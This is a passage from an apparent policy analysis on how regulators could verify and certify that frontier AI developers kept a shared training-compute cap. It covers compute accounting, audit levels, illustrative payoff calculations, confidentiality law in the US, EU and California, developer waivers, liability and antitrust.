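A notice to the European Commission includes a figure for the second of these, but officials can rely on it only if they can confirm the first. The notice contains almost nothing on the last two.

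Baker and colleagues point out that a cheat will choose whichever violation is hardest to detect, so the chance of catching Cedar is roughly that of the weakest check. If officials would detect 90% of false figures but only 25% of undeclared clusters, Cedar would use an undeclared cluster and have about a 25% chance of being caught. Spending more on checking the reported figures would hardly change that. Cedar might also combine two smaller violations, such as understating a declared run and doing the rest of the work on a hidden cluster. The paper suggests leaving a margin for this, for example by setting each check's limit at half the overall limit.

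For clusters that officials know about, Scher and Thiergart describe a method called compute accounting. The owner keeps a register of what its chips did, and the verifier confirms enough entries to show that the chips' unconfirmed time was too short for a forbidden run. One way to confirm an entry is to repeat part of the work in a data center that both sides trust and see whether the results match.

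Officials would have to check the largest developers most thoroughly, and these are the developers whose restraint matters most to their rivals. At 40% of peak performance, a run of 10^27 FLOP takes about 350 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip working for one hour). Alder's 200,000 chips provide about 870 million chip-hours between 1 January and 30 June, so officials would have to account for at least 60% of that time to rule out a hidden run above the cap. For Cedar, with 400,000 chips, they would have to account for 80%. If a hidden run could reach 50% of peak, these shares would rise to 68% and 84%.

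A regulator could vouch for smaller developers much more easily. Heim and colleagues note that cloud companies already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, and that customers can hardly falsify these billing records. Multiplying the chips' peak speed by the rental time gives an upper limit on the computation the customer could have done there. A company that had only 30,000 chips for the whole half-year could have performed at most 9.4×10^26 FLOP, even if they ran at peak speed throughout. If the company had no chips elsewhere, a regulator could certify that it had kept the promise without knowing anything about what it trained. For Alder, the same calculation gives a limit of 6.3×10^27 FLOP, which is too high to be useful.

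The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a reporting system that would also use cloud companies. A developer would notify its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the cloud company would check for this notice before providing the chips. The check would catch a customer who had filed no notice. It would work less well for developers that own their data centers or have an exclusive partnership with a cloud company, as Heim and colleagues say some leading developers do, because the company confirming the notice would be the developer itself or a business with a stake in its success.

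### Which checks are ready

Baker and colleagues describe six possible layers of verification, each of which might eventually be enough by itself. Three use hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three are whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by governments. Baker and colleagues expect that determined cheats could get around the hardware until much more research is done. Methods that rely on people are closer to ready, but it is unclear how well they would work.

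The UN Scientific Advisory Board found no consensus about hardware that could verify compliance between countries. Expert estimates ranged from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible. The board holds that self-reporting cannot replace outside verification, but accepts that self-reports, perhaps along with records protected by cryptography, may have to come first.

Scher and Thiergart also think that most of the methods they examine need years of research, but that physical access can often make up for missing technology. They estimate that inspectors could count chips and install cameras in less than a year. They also propose dividing a cluster into groups of, say, 128 chips and severely limiting the flow of data between groups. The chips could still answer customers' questions, but they could not efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could verify the limits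 from the cables and cameras without seeing the developer's code.

That proposal seems particularly suitable for a shared commitment because it would keep the most sensitive information inside the company. But a developer that had promised to stay within 10^27 FLOP would still want to train smaller models. It could accept the proposal's limits only on chips set aside for customers, and would probably dislike having to ask inspectors before moving chips between jobs.

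### What different levels of audit could show

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four levels of assurance for outside audits of AI companies. It covers safety and security generally, but it also says at which levels an audit could detect undisclosed training runs. Its cost estimates are very rough, and its dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments beginning soon after January 2026.

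| Level | Duration | Estimated cost | Could it find an undisclosed run? | When it could be ready |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Weeks to a few months | $300,000–$600,000 | No | Already possible |
| 2 | Months | $1 million or more | No | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 | Several years | Several million dollars a year | Major runs, with adequate compute accounting | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4 | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | Even relatively small runs | Possibly late 2027 |

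At the first level, auditors mostly take the company's word. At the second, they see samples of training logs and records of how the company allocates its compute, but they assume the samples are representative and nobody is deceiving them. That would be a reasonable way to look for sloppy safety work, but it wouldn't reassure a rival worried about deliberate cheating, because the auditors assume there is none.

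The third level is the first that would suit a compliance certificate. One of the paper's sample findings for this level is that "compute accounting confirms no undisclosed runs exceeding the agreed threshold". To make that finding, auditors would need continuous monitoring, access to all the company's models and the authority to examine any system or decision. Someone other than the company would have to pay them.

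Even so, Brundage and colleagues say that a very skeptical party would not rely on this level when the stakes were very high. Alder might well be such a party. The fourth level, meant for that situation, adds unannounced inspections, several independent teams of auditors and tests for tampering with chips. Brundage and colleagues considered this level infeasible when they wrote the paper.

Cost is unlikely to stop developers from using the higher levels. Companies that spend billions of dollars a year on AI could easily afford several million for an audit. The harder problems are building tools that work, finding enough qualified auditors, and persuading companies to give them access.

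### The regulators' staff and powers

The European Commission would have the best compute reports, but it has few people to check them. Staff counts vary with the date and the teams included. Stan's figure of 36 covers only the unit that evaluates models. Pisonero Hernández's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office* reports that Henna Virkkunen had earlier told a member of the European Parliament that the AI Office employed more than 140 people, including over 40 in its safety unit. Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the safety and compliance units together and reports that about 40 more positions should become available in 2027.

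If the safety unit dealt only with Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, it would have seven or eight people for each. They must also cover cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so few could spend their time examining chip registers. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls the office significantly under-resourced and cites the think tank Pour Demain's recommendation that at least 160 staff supervise general-purpose models by 2030.

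The Commission's powers to examine a model are stronger. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it request access to a model's weights, source code and hosting infrastructure. Officials can ask for everything the company's own employees can see, and can have the company switch off logging so that it cannot watch what they do. The Commission may also appoint outside experts, who could make up for some of the missing staff.

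An expert with access to a model's weights could count its parameters exactly, then combine that count with the number of training tokens to estimate the training compute. The estimate would be only partly independent of the company, because the number of tokens can't be determined from the weights and would have to come from the company's records.

All of these checks start with a model that officials already know about. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office can evaluate "the general-purpose AI model concerned" to judge compliance when other information is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks. Neither that article nor the new regulation's rules on access mention searching data centers for undeclared runs. The Commission could ask a company in writing whether it had made any such runs, but it would then be relying on another self-report.

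OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face in July showed that the EU may know little about models inside a company. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the breach from a company blog post, according to the Chinese business news outlet Yicai.

American officials are even less able to vouch for a developer, because they currently have no mandatory compute figures to check. No regulator seems able to provide the third level of assurance for now. The Commission comes closest, since it could investigate a notice that looked wrong.

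### When a certificate changes a decision

Even an imperfect certificate is useful if it gives Alder enough confidence in its rival's compliance to hold back. A simple calculation shows how good the regulator's checks would have to be. The numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured what restraint or racing is worth to a developer.

Suppose first that Alder has one rival, Birch, and values the possible outcomes as follows:

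| | Birch restrains itself | Birch races |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Alder restrains itself** | 4 | 0 |
| **Alder races** | 3 | 2 |

If *p* is the chance that Birch complies, restraint is worth 4*p* to Alder on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or *p* + 2. Restraint is at least as good when 4*p* ≥ *p* + 2, which means *p* must be at least 2/3.

Alder initially believes there is a 60% chance that Birch complies. At that probability, restraint is worth 2.4 to Alder and racing is worth 2.6, so Alder races, even though it would prefer that both hold back. Learning that Birch has filed an unchecked report leaves Alder's estimate at 60%, because Birch would file a clean report whether or not it had complied.

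Suppose a regulator checks Birch. It gives a clean certificate to 98% of developers that comply and catches half of those that don't. Out of 1,000 cases, Birch would comply in 600 and cheat in 400. The regulator would issue a clean certificate in 588 of the cases where Birch complied and 200 of those where it cheated. A clean certificate would be correct in 588 of 788 cases, or about 75%, so Alder would hold back.

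If the regulator caught only a quarter of the 400 cheats, the other 300 would get clean certificates. Alder's confidence would rise to 588/888, or about 66%, just short of what Alder needs.

| What Alder learns about Birch | Chance that Birch complies | Value of restraint | Value of racing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| It has filed an unchecked report | 60% | 2.40 | 2.60 |
| It has a clean certificate from a regulator that catches a quarter of violators | 66% | 2.65 | 2.66 |
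| It has a clean certificate from a regulator that catches half of violators | 75% | 2.98 | 2.75 |

In this example, the regulator needs to catch only about 27% of violators to change Alder's mind. That is encouraging, but the figure depends heavily on how much Alder trusted Birch to begin with. If Alder was only 40% confident in Birch, the regulator would have to catch about 67%. If Alder was 80% confident, it would hold back without any certificate, and only a refusal to certify Birch could change its decision. If the regulator catches half of violators, a refusal would lower Alder's confidence from 80% to about 14%.

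A third developer makes the regulator's task harder. Suppose Alder needs both Birch and Cedar to comply, gives each a 60% chance of complying, and treats their decisions as independent. Clean certificates from a regulator that catches half of violators would raise each chance to 75%, but the chance that both comply would be only about 56%. The regulator would have to catch about two-thirds of violators for Alder to hold back.

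The risk of wrongly refusing an honest developer also grows with the number of certificates. If three compliant developers each need one every month for six months, the regulator makes 18 decisions. If it wrongly refuses 2% of the time and its errors are independent, it has about a 30% chance of making at least one wrongful refusal. A commitment that collapsed after a single refusal would therefore be quite fragile, even if every developer kept it.

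Repeated checks might catch more violators. Two independent checks that each catch a quarter of violators would together catch about 44%, but in practice the checks probably would not be independent. For example, if Cedar has put its secret run in a rented cluster abroad that inspectors never visit, monthly checks of its main data center will not find it.

### When racing alone pays more

The example so far assumes that Alder prefers joint restraint to racing ahead of a rival that holds back. Suppose instead that racing alone is worth 5, perhaps because the winner could dominate the market for years. Racing is now worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 3*p* + 2, which exceeds 4*p* for every possible value of *p*. This is a strict prisoner's dilemma, which assurance alone cannot solve, because even if Alder were certain that Birch would comply, it would get 5 from racing and only 4 from restraint.

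The regulator's checks could still help by making it harder for Alder to race in secret. Suppose that if the regulator catches Alder, Birch starts racing too, soon enough to cut Alder's payoff from 5 to 2. If Alder is certain that Birch will otherwise comply, restraint is at least as good as racing once the chance of being caught reaches one-third. If Alder is less sure of Birch, that chance has to be higher. For example, if the regulator catches half of violators and Birch has a clean certificate, Alder still does slightly better by racing, with an expected payoff of 3.1 against 3.0 for restraint.

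A penalty could close the remaining gap, but only if it applied to breaking the shared commitment. The European Commission can fine a company for filing a false notice, but not for a large training run that it reports correctly.

The calculation doesn't settle whether the real payoffs are closer to the first example or the second, which is probably the most important question it leaves open. The developers' public statements fit the first example. But a company that preferred to race alone would also have reason to make those statements, since it would benefit if its rivals believed them.

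### Whether developers would report less candidly

Using compute reports for certificates might make the reports worse. A developer that now files a figure for a safety regulator would know that the figure could also lead rivals to resume racing, or reveal that the developer had broken a promise. It might have its lawyers review every draft, choose the lowest defensible estimate and stop volunteering information.

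The EU's 30% error margin gives developers plenty of room to choose a convenient method of estimating compute. The guidelines require a developer's best judgment, but officials would find it hard to prove that such a choice was dishonest.

If the European Commission vouched for developers, it could lose their candor as well as accurate figures. Its guidelines encourage "close informal cooperation" while developers are training their models, and it expects developers of models with systemic risk to report proactively. Engineers might tell a safety official that a training run is behaving strangely or may grow larger than planned, but they would be less willing to do so if the official also decided whether to issue next month's certificate.

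Penalties for lying to a regulator make certificates somewhat more credible, but they may not deter a company that thinks it probably won't be caught. If a company facing a maximum fine of €600 million, as in the earlier example, thought it had a one-in-four chance of being caught, the expected fine would be at most €150 million. The company might still risk it if it expected a few months' lead to be worth billions. The fine would deter much better if the chance of detection were higher.

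Whistleblowers could raise that chance. The AI Office has opened a confidential channel for people who work with AI providers, and Mätzler reports that it launched the channel alongside a general complaint tool. Baker and colleagues think that how well whistleblowing works depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are. If 100 people knew about a secret run and each independently had a 1% chance of reporting it, there would be about a 63% chance that at least one would report it. Real colleagues' decisions are not independent, because they share an employer, often own its stock and may all believe that the run is justified. A company could also tell most of its staff that the run was permitted.

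Whistleblowers would also have to know what counts as a violation. The AI Office's channel is for suspected breaches of the law. An employee could report that Cedar had sent the Commission a false figure, but if Cedar had reported the run correctly and broken only its promise to Alder and Birch, there would be no breach of the AI Act to disclose.

Penalties and whistleblowers would therefore protect the required figures more than they would protect voluntary cooperation. The law can punish a false answer, but it cannot easily punish an engineer for not calling an official. No regulator has yet used compute reports in this way, so there is no direct evidence of how much cooperation would be lost.

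Certificates could also make some developers more forthcoming. A company that has kept its promise wants its rivals to believe that it has, because otherwise they may start racing. It therefore has a reason to give the regulator a more precise figure than the law requires, and perhaps to let inspectors in. Developers close to the cap or above it would gain the most from vague reports.

A regulator could reduce the conflict by asking for a separate declaration for the certificate, signed by a senior executive and covering only the agreed cap. It could assign different officials to handle the declaration and promise that they won't use what engineers tell the safety staff informally. But if the safety staff learned about a secret training run, they would have to either break the regulator's promise or let their colleagues unknowingly issue a false certificate.

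## Whether secrecy law lets a regulator speak to a rival

Suppose a regulator has checked Cedar thoroughly and found that it kept its promise. Officials might still break the law by telling Alder and Birch. None of the secrecy rules that protect these filings mentions compliance certificates, so officials would have to work out from general provisions what they may say. The likely answers are:

| Law | May officials give a rival the report? | May they share a conclusion? | Does Cedar's consent help? |
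| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| US Defense Production Act | No, unless the president finds that secrecy harms national defense | Probably not | Yes, if officials also stop treating the information as confidential |
| US Trade Secrets Act | No, unless another law authorizes it | Doubtful | Probably |
| EU AI Act and EU treaty | No | Perhaps, if it does Cedar no serious harm | Mostly, but Cedar cannot waive the public's interest in secrecy |
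| California's SB 53 | No | Unclear | Probably |

### The Defense Production Act's confidentiality clause

No American developer currently has to send the federal government a compute report. Federal secrecy law still matters because the Department of Commerce may hold the answers to its 2024 survey and could use the Defense Production Act to ask for new ones.

Section 705 of that act (*Investigations; records; reports; subpoenas; right to counsel* in the U.S. Code) lets the president collect information from companies. Under subsection (d), if the company asks for confidential treatment or the president considers the information confidential, nobody may disclose it unless the president determines that withholding it is "contrary to the interest of the national defense". An official who willfully breaks this rule faces up to a year in prison or a fine of up to $10,000.

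The clause plainly covers Cedar's report. It probably also covers a statement that the report shows no run above 10^27 FLOP, since that fact comes from the report. An official could argue that the statement is the government's own conclusion, not information obtained from Cedar. That argument would be a little stronger if officials had inspected Cedar's data centers themselves, but section 705 also authorizes inspections, so the clause protects what they learn there too.

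Agencies often get around this kind of restriction by publishing totals for a whole industry. With only three developers, a total conceals very little. If officials announced that none of the three had started a run above the cap, Alder would learn the same thing as it would from separate certificates for Birch and Cedar.

The national-defense exception gives the president broad discretion. The act defines national defense to include homeland security and the protection of critical infrastructure, so a president could argue that an uncontrolled race was producing models that endanger both, and that developers would slow down if they knew more about each other. But the exception depends on the president's view of what defense requires. When BIS explained its survey, it expressed an interest in stimulating AI development. A president who wanted American companies to go faster would have no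 reason to make the finding.

Section 705 is in force but is due to expire on 11 December 2026. A provision reproduced in the Congressional Record (2026) extended most of the act to that date from 30 September, and the stopgap law containing it was signed in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026). The U.S. Code's *Termination of chapter* does not list section 705 among the act's permanent sections.

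Congress will probably renew the act eventually. It has done so at least 53 times since 1950, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), although the act lapsed in October and November 2025. The bill the report describes would extend the act to 2031 and raise the maximum fine for unlawful disclosure to $100,000. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0 in April.

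It is unclear how another lapse would affect information the government already holds. Section 705 lets the president collect information for two years after the act ends, yet the termination clause ends section 705 itself. The next section of the act preserves prosecutions for offenses committed before the end date but does not mention disclosures made afterward. Officials would be unwise to treat a lapse as permission to talk, because another criminal law would still apply to them.

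### The Trade Secrets Act and requests for records

That law is the Trade Secrets Act, which has no expiry date and covers federal employees generally. It forbids them from revealing companies' confidential business information "in any manner or to any extent not authorized by law". Offenders must be fired and can be imprisoned for up to a year. The words "to any extent" are a problem for certificates, because even a yes-or-no answer reveals something about Cedar's operations.

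Another law can authorize the disclosure. In *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* (1979), which began when the carmaker tried to stop the government from releasing reports about its workforce, the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation counts as authorization only if it has the force of law and rests on a power that Congress granted. Commerce therefore could not authorize the disclosure with an internal memo or a press release. The Court also held that a company cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act, but can ask a court to review an agency's decision to disclose. Cedar could use such a case to delay a certificate, perhaps until after the training run had ended.

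If Alder requested Cedar's report under the Freedom of Information Act, the agency would almost certainly refuse. The act exempts trade secrets and confidential commercial information that the government obtains from people or companies. For decades, to withhold information it had compelled a company to provide, an agency generally had to show in court that releasing it would cause substantial competitive harm or make such information harder to collect.

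*Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader* (2019) made it easier for agencies to refuse Freedom of Information Act requests for confidential commercial information. A South Dakota newspaper had asked the Department of Agriculture how much each grocery store received in food-stamp payments. The Supreme Court held that information can be confidential even if disclosing it would not cause competitive harm, at least when its owner customarily and actually keeps it private and the government has promised to do the same. The Court did not decide whether the exemption applies without such a promise. Developers closely guard their compute figures, and a report filed under section 705 would come with a promise of secrecy, so the exemption should easily cover it.

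This exemption lets an agency withhold a record but does not require it to. The ban on disclosing Cedar's report would come from the Trade Secrets Act and section 705. The Freedom of Information Act also covers only existing records, so Alder could not use it to make officials answer a question about Cedar.

Once written, however, a certificate would be a record that anyone could request. It might be exempt from disclosure if it only summarized Cedar's report, but it would be harder to withhold if it were based on the regulator's own analysis, because courts generally do not treat an agency's own work as information obtained from a person. The developers should therefore expect that journalists and foreign competitors may eventually read their certificates.

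### When disclosure takes a company's property

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use, and a trade secret can be property. In the leading case, *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) test data to register its pesticides. The EPA could use the data when considering competitors' applications and could make some of the data public.

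The Supreme Court's answer depended on what the law had promised when Monsanto submitted the data:

- Before October 1972, the pesticide law did not promise secrecy, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it and disclosure took nothing.
- From October 1972 to September 1978, the law let companies mark data as trade secrets and promised to protect them. Disclosing or using those data contrary to the promise could be a taking.
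- After that, the law told companies in advance how the EPA could use and disclose their data. A company that submitted data anyway, in return for permission to sell a pesticide, could not complain when the EPA did so.

The answers to the 2024 AI survey most resemble Monsanto's data from the middle period, because companies supplied them under a promise of confidentiality. The resemblance is imperfect, since those companies could have read the national-defense exception before answering. For a new reporting system, Congress could follow the last period's approach and warn developers from the start that officials will tell rivals whether each developer has stayed within an agreed cap.

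A warning might not be enough if developers had to file. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the government argued that raisin growers had accepted the seizure of part of their crop by choosing to sell raisins. The Court refused to extend *Monsanto* to raisin sales because selling raisins is not a special benefit that the government grants. Training a model isn't a special benefit either, at least while developers need no license to do it.

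A favorable certificate would probably take very little from Cedar. A trade secret loses its value when rivals learn it, and they would still not know that Cedar's largest run used 6×10^26 FLOP. An unfavorable certificate could reveal a valuable plan, although a court might find it odd to compensate Cedar for having its broken promise exposed. The usual remedy under *Monsanto* is payment after the disclosure, so this rule could make certificates expensive but would not normally stop them.

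### Professional secrecy in the European Union

Article 78 of the EU AI Act requires the European Commission, and everyone else involved in applying the act, to respect the confidentiality of information they obtain in their work, especially trade secrets and confidential business information. It makes exceptions for cases covered by Article 5 of the EU's trade secrets directive, which include revealing misconduct or illegal activity in the public interest. Those exceptions might help a whistleblower who exposed a false filing, but they would be a weak basis for routine reports on whether a company had kept a private promise.

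The EU AI Act also lets the Commission exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU under suitable confidentiality arrangements, but it has no similar provision for sharing that information with a developer's competitors.

Article 339 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union also binds EU officials to professional secrecy, even after they leave their jobs. In *AKZO Chemie v Commission* (1986), a small competitor had complained about AKZO, a chemical company, and the Commission gave the competitor documents from its file. The Court of Justice held that a complainant must never receive documents containing business secrets. It also held that the Commission should have given AKZO the chance to challenge the disclosure in court before handing over the documents.

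Cedar's notification therefore could not go to Alder, but a conclusion drawn from it might. In *Bank Austria Creditanstalt v Commission* (2006), a lower EU court held that professional secrecy covers information if only a few people know it, disclosure is liable to cause serious harm, and the interests at stake objectively deserve protection. Only a few people would know the regulator's conclusion that Cedar stayed within the cap, but it would be hard to show that disclosing it would seriously harm Cedar.

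The verdict that Cedar exceeded the cap could do serious harm, so whether an official could disclose it would depend on whether Cedar deserved protection. The court in *Bank Austria* had little sympathy for a company that wanted to hide details of its competition-law infringement. But Cedar would have broken only a promise, since a large training run is legal. If the official could safely issue only good verdicts, rivals would read every silence as a bad one.

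Anyone in the EU can request documents from its institutions under Regulation 1049/2001, but the Commission must refuse if disclosure would undermine a company's commercial interests or the purpose of an investigation, unless there is an overriding public interest. A rival's wish to know whether it can safely slow down is mostly a private interest. Alder could argue that a slower race also benefits the public, but if it won, anyone else could then request the same document. That would expose the developers' secrets, which a certificate is meant to prevent.

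EU law already has a procedure in which an authority examines a secret and decides how much someone else may learn. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a woman wanted to know how an automated credit assessment had led a phone company to refuse her a contract. The Court of Justice held that if the credit company claimed trade secrets, it had to give the disputed information to a court or data protection authority, which would balance the two sides' interests. *Authority-Mediated Trade Secrecy in the AI Act* (Margoni and King, 2026) discusses the case as an example of secrecy managed by an authority. This procedure resembles a compliance certificate, but the woman had a legal right to an explanation of a decision about her, and Alder has no comparable right to information about Cedar.

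### What California may pass on

SB 53 lists who may receive certain filings, and competitors are not included. According to the text in Counsel Stack, a legal database, the attorney general or the Office of Emergency Services may send incident reports and employees' reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. In doing so, they must "strongly consider" the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security.

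That permission does not cover the quarterly summaries of internal-use risk, which are the filings most likely to contain hints of a new model. The office must restrict these summaries to staff with a specific need to know, and it would be hard to argue that a Birch employee qualifies.

The act also exempts all these filings from California's Public Records Act. As under the federal law, an exemption allows an agency to keep a record secret but does not always require it to. But a California agency that gives an exempt record to a member of the public generally loses the right to withhold it from others. If the office gave Alder one of Cedar's summaries, a newspaper could probably demand the same document.

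SB 53 does not expressly forbid officials from sharing a conclusion. It requires anonymized annual reports, which suggests that the legislature accepted some disclosure of what officials learn, but not about named developers. A cautious state lawyer would probably advise officials not to tell Alder anything about Cedar without Cedar's permission.

### Permission to speak and authority to certify

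A public agency can generally do only what legislation allows. Even if no secrecy law prevented officials from answering Alder's question, they might not have the power to issue monthly certificates, charge fees for them or inspect Cedar on its rivals' behalf.

The Defense Production Act is a poor legal basis for such a program, because officials must define the scope and purpose of an inquiry before they begin. If BIS surveyed developers to assess the defense industry and then used their answers to supervise a private agreement, a developer could object that the survey was not conducted for that purpose. The president could use the national-defense exception to permit disclosure, but the exception would not create a certification program.

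The European Commission has a similar problem. It may collect compute figures to enforce the AI Act, and its formal requests for information must state their legal basis and purpose. The act expressly requires the Commission to publish one conclusion drawn from notifications, a list of models with systemic risk. A developer that opposed certificates could argue that legislators would have said so if they had wanted the Commission to announce other conclusions about named companies.

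The Commission might be able to do more if the developers put their promise into a code of practice under the AI Act. The AI Office must regularly monitor and evaluate whether participants achieve a code's objectives, so checking the promise would be part of its work. It would still need a basis for telling each developer whether the others had kept the promise. A cap on training compute would also have to fit a code's purpose of helping developers meet the act's requirements, and the current Code contains no such cap.

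California's office has the least room, because vouching for companies isn't among the specific tasks that SB 53 gives it.

Legislators could fill this gap fairly easily, as an American export law shows. Companies that export drugs and medical devices often need to prove to foreign governments that their products meet American requirements, so Congress expressly authorized the Food and Drug Administration to certify this in writing, set a 20-day deadline, and capped the fee. An AI law could similarly let a developer request a certificate about a stated compute cap, specify what officials must check and who may receive the result, and settle the secrecy question in the same section.

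### A waiver from each developer

Until legislators pass such a law, written consent from each developer is the simplest way around most of the secrecy rules. American tax returns, for example, are confidential, but a borrower can sign a form that lets the Internal Revenue Service send income information to a mortgage lender. The lender may use it only for the purpose the borrower agreed to. Congress wrote this procedure into law, so the agency has legal authority to share the information as well as the borrower's permission.

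Cedar's waiver might read:

> Cedar agrees that the regulator may tell Alder and Birch, once a month until 31 July, whether every training run Cedar has started since 1 January is within 10^27 FLOP in both planned and actual size, as counted under the attached rules. The regulator may answer "yes", "no" or "not yet determined", and may rely on any information it holds. It may not disclose any figure, date, location or document.

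The permission to rely on any information matters because Cedar's report could show compliance while electricity records revealed a hidden run. If Cedar had consented only to a statement about its report, an official would have to say yes or stay silent. The counting rules matter too, because without them Cedar could argue that it never consented to the question the regulator answered. Alder and Birch should sign a separate promise to use the answers only for judging compliance.

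A waiver from Cedar might not be enough under section 705 of the Defense Production Act. Cedar could withdraw its request for confidential treatment, but the president, or an official acting for the president, may also have classed the information as confidential. The clause makes no exception for consent, so that decision would have to change too. Under the Trade Secrets Act and SB 53, consent should remove most of the difficulty, because Cedar would not be keeping the answer secret from companies it had agreed to tell.

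EU law protects some interests that Cedar cannot waive. Besides trade secrets, the European Commission's *Recital 167* lists public and national security, criminal and administrative proceedings, and the effective implementation of the act. If the Commission were investigating Cedar for a false notification, it might refuse to certify anything for fear of revealing the investigation.

Cedar also cannot consent for other people. A cloud company may regard its customer records as its own secret, so the regulator would need that company's permission before revealing anything from them. The regulator would also need to protect whistleblowers. In *Adams v Commission* (1985), the Commission had passed on documents that helped the drug company Hoffmann-La Roche identify the employee who supplied them. The Court of Justice held the Commission liable for half of the damage he suffered. If the regulator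 suddenly answered "no" about Cedar just after hearing from one of the few people who knew about a secret run, the answer could expose that person in the same way.

Officials could avoid some of these problems by giving the certificate to Cedar and letting Cedar forward it to its rivals. Telling a company what the regulator concluded from that company's filing does not reveal its secrets to anyone else. The regulator would still need the authority to write the certificate, and should sign it electronically so that nobody could alter it undetected. Cedar would forward only favorable certificates, but its rivals would notice if none arrived.

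### What a withdrawn waiver tells rivals

A developer could sign a waiver, start a run above the cap and withdraw its consent before the next certificate. Its rivals would be suspicious, but a developer could also withdraw for innocent reasons. Cedar's lawyers might fear a lawsuit, for example, or someone might have leaked an earlier certificate to the press.

The more common these innocent reasons are, the less Alder should infer from a withdrawal. Suppose Alder gives Cedar a 60% chance of complying and expects half of violators to withdraw. A withdrawal then lowers that chance to about 6% if 2% of compliant developers would also withdraw, and to about 23% if 10% would. Both are far below the two-thirds that Alder needed in the earlier example, so a withdrawal would affect its decision almost as much as an unfavorable certificate.

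The developers could discourage withdrawals of waivers by requiring notice. If a waiver stayed in force for 90 days after Cedar gave notice, Cedar could not hide a 72-day run by giving notice on the day the run started. Rivals would get at least two monthly answers before the run ended, assuming the regulator knew about it.

A regulator would probably stop speaking, though, if Cedar told it to. Section 705 lets a company request confidential treatment and does not provide for waiving that right in advance. An official facing a possible prison sentence would probably stay silent and leave the developers to argue about their contract. A law making consent irrevocable for a fixed period would be much safer for everyone involved.

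### Who pays if a certificate is wrong

If the regulator wrongly certified Cedar, Alder might hold back while Cedar trained a better model, and lose billions of dollars in business. Alder would probably have to bear that loss itself.

In the United States, people can sue the federal government for many kinds of negligence, but not for misrepresentation. The Supreme Court applied this exception in *United States v. Neustadt* (1961), denying compensation to a couple who had overpaid for a house after relying on a careless government appraisal. The same statute excludes claims for libel and slander, so Birch would have little chance of compensation if the regulator falsely reported that it had broken its promise. California law also generally protects public bodies from liability for their employees' misrepresentations.

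The EU must compensate people for damage its institutions cause, but only if the damage resulted from a sufficiently serious breach of a rule that protects individuals. An honest mistake in a difficult compute estimate might not be serious enough. Alder would also have to prove what it would have earned if it had kept racing.

Alder's best claim would be against Cedar, if Cedar had lied to obtain the certificate or had signed an enforceable contract. Even then, a court might take years to decide what a few months' lead was worth. The developers could agree on a sum in advance and deposit it with a neutral party, much like the bond described earlier. A company that obtained a certificate by deception would then lose its deposit to the rivals that had relied on it. A deposit would not help Alder if Cedar had been honest and the regulator had made a mistake. The developers would need insurance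 for that case, or would have to accept the risk when they signed.

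## Whether antitrust law permits the commitment and the certificate

If Alder, Birch and Cedar all sign the waiver that would let a regulator speak about them, they will have put in writing that three competitors agreed to limit what they build and to check on one another. A plaintiff could attack the promise to limit what they build as an agreement to restrict output, and the certificate as an exchange of sensitive information between competitors. The promise is the greater risk, and whether the certificate is legal depends largely on whether the promise is.

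### The cap as a restriction on output

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs their harm to competition against their benefits to competition. For a few kinds of agreement, including those to fix prices, divide markets or restrict output, courts usually apply the per se rule and don't examine the justification.

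*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) responds to Anthropic's offer to pause if its rivals verifiably did the same. Felstead, who studies antitrust at the Center for Law & AI Risk, points out that such a pause has the form of an agreement among competitors to stop developing and releasing products. A court that saw it as an output restriction would condemn it under the per se rule, however sincere the companies were.

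A cap of 10^27 FLOP is milder than a pause, and Alder's lawyers would have arguments to defend it. The cap limits compute, which is an input, so all three developers could still release as many models as they liked and sell unlimited access to them. Felstead (2025) also notes in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, a longer study of the subject, that courts hesitate to apply the per se rule to arrangements they have little experience with.

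The plaintiffs would reply that customers pay for better models. If Birch can't train a much larger model, Alder can keep charging a high price for its old one. The plaintiffs would add that the three developers aren't making anything together that requires a cap, unlike sports teams, which need common rules to run a league. That reply seems fairly strong, so a bare cap on size has a real chance of falling under the per se rule.

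The promise might be unlawful even under the rule of reason. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), an engineers' association had banned its members from competitive bidding because, it said, low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court called that defense "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition is good for the public, so the engineers could not argue that it was too dangerous for their profession. In *NCAA v. Alston* (2021), the Court likewise rejected the argument that the social value of college sports justified relaxing the law for them, and suggested that the association take such arguments to Congress.

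Alder's best reason for the cap, that a race between developers could end in catastrophe, closely resembles the engineers' argument. Felstead sees some merit in treating frontier AI differently, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall mostly on people who never bought anything from the developers. A court might be more lenient toward a monitored pause triggered by a dangerous test result. But a company's lawyers have to decide now whether to risk years of litigation, and Felstead thinks they may have good reason to advise against an agreement.

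### Four ways to arrange a pause

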